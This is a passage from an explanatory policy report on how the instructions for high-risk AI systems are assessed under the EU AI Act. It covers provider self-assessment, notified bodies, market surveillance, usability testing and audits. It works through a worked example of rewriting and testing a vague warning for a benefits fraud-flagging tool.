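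A deployer's response should depend on whether officers missed the warning or ignored it. If they haven't read the manual, the upload screen could display a warning that the photograph is too poor. If they know it is too poor and search anyway, the software could reject it. Rejecting poor photographs would also protect people from searches by officers who never opened the manual, but it could block a useful lead, so the provider would have to test where to set the quality limit.

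Detroit's rule doesn't depend on an officer remembering a warning either, as long as someone checks for independent evidence before the officer seeks a warrant. Under Wisconsin's cautions, each judge still decides how much a score should count. Detroit could test whether its rule works better than a warning by comparing a sample of warrant applications from before and after the settlement, including those supervisors rejected.

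## How documentation is checked

In most of the cases above, people did not learn that a warning had failed until someone had crashed, gone to jail or lost a business. An earlier check might have found the weakness, but each kind of check covers only part of the problem.

| Check | Who does it | What they look at | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | The provider | Its own procedures and technical documentation | Anything its staff take for granted |
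| Outside assessment | A notified body, an independent assessor that a public authority has approved | The same procedures and documentation, and the data where relevant | How overseers behave, unless it asks for a test |
| Market surveillance | A public authority, after the sale | Documentation, data and sometimes source code | Weaknesses in systems it never examines |
| Usability test | The provider, with representative users | Mistakes in important tasks | Rare mistakes, and habits that take months to form |
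| Public audit | A court of audit or similar body | How agencies manage their algorithms | Whether staff make better decisions |
| Purchasing check | The deployer | The supplier's documents and, ideally, results on the deployer's own cases | Facts the supplier withholds |

### Assessment before a system is sold

Under the AI Act, who assesses a high-risk system depends mainly on what the system is for. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, providers assess their own systems if the use falls under points 2 to 8 of Annex III, which include benefits and recruitment. So the software firm would decide for itself whether its instructions for the fraud flag are clear and complete. It knows the system better than an outsider could, but if its reviewers already know that the test claims came from employees, they may not notice that the instructions leave this out.

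Even an honest self-assessment can have gaps if the provider can't get enough technical information about a model that another firm supplied. Punzi and colleagues describe this problem for recruitment tools. Their list of questions may help find the gaps, but they leave its empirical evaluation to future work.

The rules for biometric systems are stricter. A provider may assess its own system only if it has applied harmonised standards, or common specifications that the Commission can issue instead. For as long as the standards are drafts and the Commission has issued no specifications, a notified body must assess the system. If the system is for the police, for immigration or asylum authorities, or for EU institutions, a market surveillance authority does this instead.

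The Digital Omnibus changed the rules for AI in products. According to the official text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a medical device goes through the assessment that medical device law prescribes, which includes the AI Act's requirements. A manufacturer doesn't need an outside assessor just because its product contains high-risk AI. By August 2027, the Commission must specify where product law already protects people well enough to limit some of the Act's requirements, which could include Articles 13 and 14. Hospitals therefore can't yet be sure that a medical device will come with everything Article 13 lists.

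The Omnibus also moved machinery to a part of Annex I where most of the Act doesn't apply directly. If the driverless forklift is high-risk only because it is a machine, the instructions for its stop button will have to follow machinery law instead of Article 13.

Where a notified body is involved, it follows the procedure on the European Commission's *Annex VII* page. It assesses the provider's quality management system, which covers how the provider designs, tests and monitors its AI systems, and later carries out periodic audits. It also examines the technical documentation, including the instructions for use. The body can demand further evidence or tests, and must run adequate tests itself if the provider's don't satisfy it. It gets access to the trained model only after other reasonable means have failed.

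An assessor with access to the test data could find that it includes no self-employed claimants and ask why the instructions don't say so. Annex VII does not expressly require a test with overseers. The assessor could demand one because it checks compliance with Article 14, but it might also accept a well-written manual as sufficient evidence.

A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but changes the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial, even when they affect the system's performance. If the provider planned to retrain the fraud model every January, an assessor may not see the instructions again, so the provider has to notice when the figures in them are wrong.

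### What the standards would add

Whether the presumption of compliance that comes with a harmonised standard is good for overseers depends on what the standards require providers to test.

*Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, says the standards should set criteria for testing whether oversight measures work, "involving natural persons as required". The phrase "as required" allows a test without any people.

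The draft standard on human oversight has a clause titled "Testing for automation bias", but its text is not freely available. DIN's contents list shows the next heading on the same page, so the clause is less than a page long. The title doesn't show whether providers must recruit real overseers, how many errors they must plant, or which result counts as a failure.

CEN-CENELEC's draft standard on quality management, *prEN 18286* (2025), requires instructions that are clear and accessible to the intended deployers. A note adds that the readers can include professional end-users without a technical background, which comes closer to covering the caseworker than Article 13 does. Providers must also be able to link each version of a system to its instructions, which would help a deployer notice that its copy is out of date.

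The same draft requires providers to take each system's instructions into account when validating it. The test plan must include numerical limits or another suitable measure for accepting the results. A provider that sets a limit in advance will find it harder to explain away a bad result. But it could apply the limit to the model's error rate alone, because the clause doesn't require overseers to take part in the tests.

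According to VDE, a planned standard on conformity assessment, prEN 18285, will set out the types of evidence for each requirement of the Act. If it accepts a training slide as evidence that overseers are aware of automation bias, providers will have little reason to test the overseers.

A supplier may offer a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. The European Commission says the standard's goals and definitions differ from those of the quality management system that the Act requires. A buyer can't rely on the certificate as proof that the instructions meet Article 13.

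### What authorities can demand after the sale

Market surveillance authorities check systems that are already on the market. According to the European Commission's *Article 74* page, providers must give these authorities full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and testing data, as far as their tasks require it. An authority can see the source code only if it needs the code to assess compliance and checks based on the data and documentation have been exhausted or proved insufficient.

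The data is usually more useful than the code for judging instructions. An authority could use the test data to recalculate the error rate for each group of claimants and compare the results with the manual. It could not learn from the code how many self-employed people were in the test.

The Omnibus makes the EU's AI Office responsible for supervising some systems, mainly those built on a general-purpose model from the same provider. The AI Office can inspect premises, question staff and appoint independent experts. It must publish its decisions on non-compliance, so providers may eventually learn which omissions it takes seriously. Equality bodies and others that protect fundamental rights can obtain documentation through a market surveillance authority when they need it for their work.

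Under Article 99 of the Act, a provider that breaches its duties can face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Giving authorities incorrect or misleading information can cost up to €7.5 million or 1%. For smaller firms, the limit is the lower of the two amounts. Each member state decides how far fines apply to public authorities, so a city that ignores the instructions may not have to pay a fine.

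Under one change in the Omnibus, when a firm turns somebody else's AI system into a high-risk one and so becomes its provider, the original provider must tell the firm about the system's "known limitations and failure modes". Breaching this duty can also lead to a fine. The original provider can avoid the duty by clearly stating that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The duty only covers informing the new provider, which still has to pass the failure modes on to the caseworker.

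These documentation duties do not yet apply to high-risk systems, so there is no enforcement record. Nobody knows how closely notified bodies will read instructions or whether an authority will ever fine a provider for a vague warning. Delays in the standards and in national arrangements for conformity assessment have made compliance more burdensome than expected, according to the preamble of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Omnibus.

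The caseworker may have to wait longer than others. If the city already uses the fraud tool when the duties begin in December 2027, the Act will generally cover it only after its design changes significantly. The final deadline for systems intended for public authorities is 2 August 2030.

### Tests with users

Manufacturers of medical devices have much more experience of testing whether people can use a product safely. The FDA's 2016 guidance on human factors recommends that they first identify the critical tasks, in which a mistake could cause serious harm. People who resemble the real users then perform these tasks in realistic conditions, using the final design and the instructions and training that real users would get. The guidance recommends testing at least 15 people from each group of users and leaving time between training and testing, because people forget some of what they are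 taught.

When participants make a mistake, the testers ask them what happened to find the cause. Suppose a tool for reading chest X-rays is unsuitable for children under five, and three of 15 radiographers use it on a three-year-old. If they never saw the exclusion, the manufacturer could put it beside the date-of-birth field. If they saw it but thought it applied only to newborns, the wording is unclear. The manufacturer might also have the software reject X-rays of children under five.

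IEC 62366-1, the international standard on the usability of medical devices, treats the accompanying documents as part of the user interface, so a confusing manual counts as a design fault. It also distinguishes tests during development, which help improve the design, from a final test of whether people can use the finished product safely.

Testing a warning on 15 people is enough to find common misunderstandings. If 20% of users would misread the warning, the chance that at least one of the 15 does so is 1 − 0.8¹⁵, or about 96%. If only 2% would misread it, the chance falls to 26%. In a hospital with 500 users, about ten would then misread the warning, and the test would probably have missed the problem.

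In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA recommends that manufacturers of AI-enabled devices manage the risks that arise when information is missing or unclear. The guidance includes usability evaluation as a way to test whether people understand what they need to know.

Judging an output is often an overseer's critical task, so a usability test should count accepting a wrong output as a mistake. Manufacturers of software that marks suspicious areas on scans already run studies that compare doctors' accuracy with and without the software. But all the doctors in such a study normally get the same instructions, so the results can't show whether the instructions help.

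### Public audits and buyers' checks

Public auditors can examine many agencies at once and have no product to sell. In 2022, the Netherlands Court of Audit assessed nine Dutch government algorithms against a framework covering governance, data and models, privacy, IT controls and ethics. Only three met all the basic requirements. The police, for instance, had not checked a crime forecasting tool for bias, so officers could not have learned about any bias from a manual.

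In 2024, the same court surveyed 70 government organisations, which reported 433 AI systems and had not assessed the risks of more than half. The organisations supplied these figures themselves, so any AI they didn't know they were using would be missing. Audits of this kind are good at finding work that nobody has done, but they are not designed to measure whether staff catch more errors after reading a manual.

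In a 2025 paper on human oversight, the European Data Protection Supervisor questioned common assumptions, such as the belief that a person in the process will notice the system's errors. The Supervisor will be the market surveillance authority for most EU institutions. If it is equally sceptical in that role, an EU agency will need more evidence of oversight than an organisational chart naming the person responsible.

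Buyers can ask for information before they sign a contract, when the supplier has the most reason to answer. The Coalition for Health AI, a US group that includes hospitals and technology companies, publishes a model card for this purpose, which developers fill in with the intended use, known risks and limitations, known biases and test results. The coalition designed the card partly around the now-repealed federal disclosure rule for health software.

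A completed card is still the supplier's own account, so the city could ask for the test report behind each figure, the number of cases in each group and the version tested. It could also run the fraud tool on its own 1,000 investigated claims before paying for it. This would have revealed the false flags on self-employed claimants even if the software firm didn't know about them. A small town with 40 investigated claims couldn't do this alone, but several towns could pool their claims.

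### Assessing one sentence

Suppose the instructions for the fraud tool contain the sentence "Performance may vary across populations." An assessor could test it in five ways.

| Test | How to do it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Compare the sentence with the test records and known faults | Fails: it omits the group, the size and direction of the errors, and what to do |
| Accuracy | Look for evidence that contradicts it | Passes, but only because no result could contradict it |
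| Specificity | Ask two reviewers which of 20 claims it applies to | Fails: they would have to guess |
| Comprehension | Ask caseworkers what it means for the joiner's claim | Probably fails: "populations" could mean age groups, cities or nationalities |
| Effect on decisions | Run a trial with and without it | Unknown, but it gives no reason to treat any two claims differently |

To improve the sentence, the provider needs evidence. Suppose it uses the city's 1,000 investigated claims and looks through the 57 wrong flags on self-employed people. In 49 of them, deposits that varied from month to month had raised the score. It can then write:

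> Version 3.2 often mistakes irregular income for hidden income. Among 1,000 claims the city investigated in 2026, the tool flagged 57 of 190 honest self-employed claimants (30%) and 38 of 760 other honest claimants (5%). If a flagged claimant's deposits vary from month to month, compare them with invoices or payslips before you stop the payment. If the deposits match and you see no other sign of fraud, dismiss the flag. If they don't match, follow the usual procedure for suspected fraud. We have not tested the tool separately on seasonal workers.

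The new entry is complete for this limitation because it covers who is affected, how often, why, what to do and what remains unknown. Other weaknesses, such as forged payslips, need their own entries.

An assessor can check the entry's accuracy by recounting the claims and reading the 57 files. The 30% is an estimate, with a 95% confidence interval from about 24% to 37%, but even the lower end is far above 5%. The entry is specific enough for two reviewers to sort most files the same way. If they disagree about how much variation counts, the provider can add a numerical threshold.

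To test comprehension, the provider could recruit 15 caseworkers who did not help write the entry. It would ask each of them what they would do about a flagged joiner with irregular deposits, and about a flagged shop assistant with a steady wage. The second question identifies readers who have concluded that every flag is wrong. The entry would pass if at least 13 caseworkers answered both questions correctly. The screen might then show a shorter version beside the flag: "Deposits vary: compare with invoices before stopping payment."

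The fifth test needs a trial, because caseworkers who can explain an entry may still ignore it when they are busy. The provider could use 50 past claims whose true outcomes are known. The system flagged 40 of them, 28 wrongly and 12 correctly, which is close to the mix in the city's figures. Twenty of the wrong flags involve irregular income, and the other eight have different causes, such as merged records. The system did not flag the remaining ten claims, but three are fraudulent. The eight wrong flags unrelated to irregular income and the three missed frauds would help show whether caseworkers who know about one weakness stop looking for others.

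Fifty caseworkers judge the files at their normal speed. The provider gives a random half of the caseworkers instructions that include the new entry, and gives the other half instructions without it. If the entry is meant for the manual, the first group should read it some weeks before the test. If it is meant for the screen, it should appear beside the flag during the test. The claims are all old, so the caseworkers' answers don't affect anyone's rent.

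The provider then compares the share of wrong flags each group rejects and the share of right flags each group accepts. If the entry raises the first share and lowers the second, it may simply have made caseworkers more suspicious of every flag, but it could still be worth having. Suppose again that paying a fraudulent claim does twice as much harm as stopping an honest one. Among the city's 135 flags, rejecting 15 percentage points more of the 95 wrong ones would keep about 14 honest claims from being stopped. That benefit would outweigh the harm unless the share of the 40 right flags that caseworkers accept fell by more than about 18 points.

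Fifty people should be enough for this comparison. If caseworkers differ moderately from one another (an intraclass correlation of 0.1), the trial would have at least an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 65% in the share of wrong flags that caseworkers reject. The margin of error for the change in the share of right flags they accept would be about 9 percentage points, small enough to detect a fall of 18. The result would apply only to files like those in the trial.

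### What small providers can afford

At six minutes a file, each caseworker would need five hours, so the trial would take 250 hours. At €45 an hour, that is about €11,000, not including preparing the files or analysing the results. A firm with four employees and 30 known limitations can't spend that on every entry. It may also have no customer with 50 caseworkers to spare. The Act lets small providers use a simplified form for their technical documentation, which notified bodies must accept, but the form only reduces the writing they have to do, and they still need to do the testing.

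A small provider has several cheaper alternatives:

- It can stop after the comprehension test. Fifteen one-hour interviews will find most confusing wording, though they can't show whether decisions improve.
- It can have the same caseworkers judge one set of files before reading the entry and a similar set afterwards. Comparing each person with herself requires fewer people, but some of the improvement may come from practice.
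- A customer can introduce the entry in half its teams first. After three months, an independent colleague re-examines a random sample of flagged claims from both halves. This is closest to real work, but it moves the cost to the customer, and the true answer isn't always clear.
- Providers of similar tools can share a trial of the same kind of warning. The result may not carry over fully to each tool, so each provider should still test comprehension.

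Under the Omnibus, each member state must have at least one regulatory sandbox by August 2027. Providers can develop and test systems there under an authority's supervision, sometimes in real conditions. A small firm could propose a trial of its instructions in one.

It would be reasonable to reserve full trials for weaknesses where the overseer is the main protection against serious harm. A warning that the tool wrongly accuses 30% of honest self-employed claimants probably needs a full trial, while one about slow loading doesn't.
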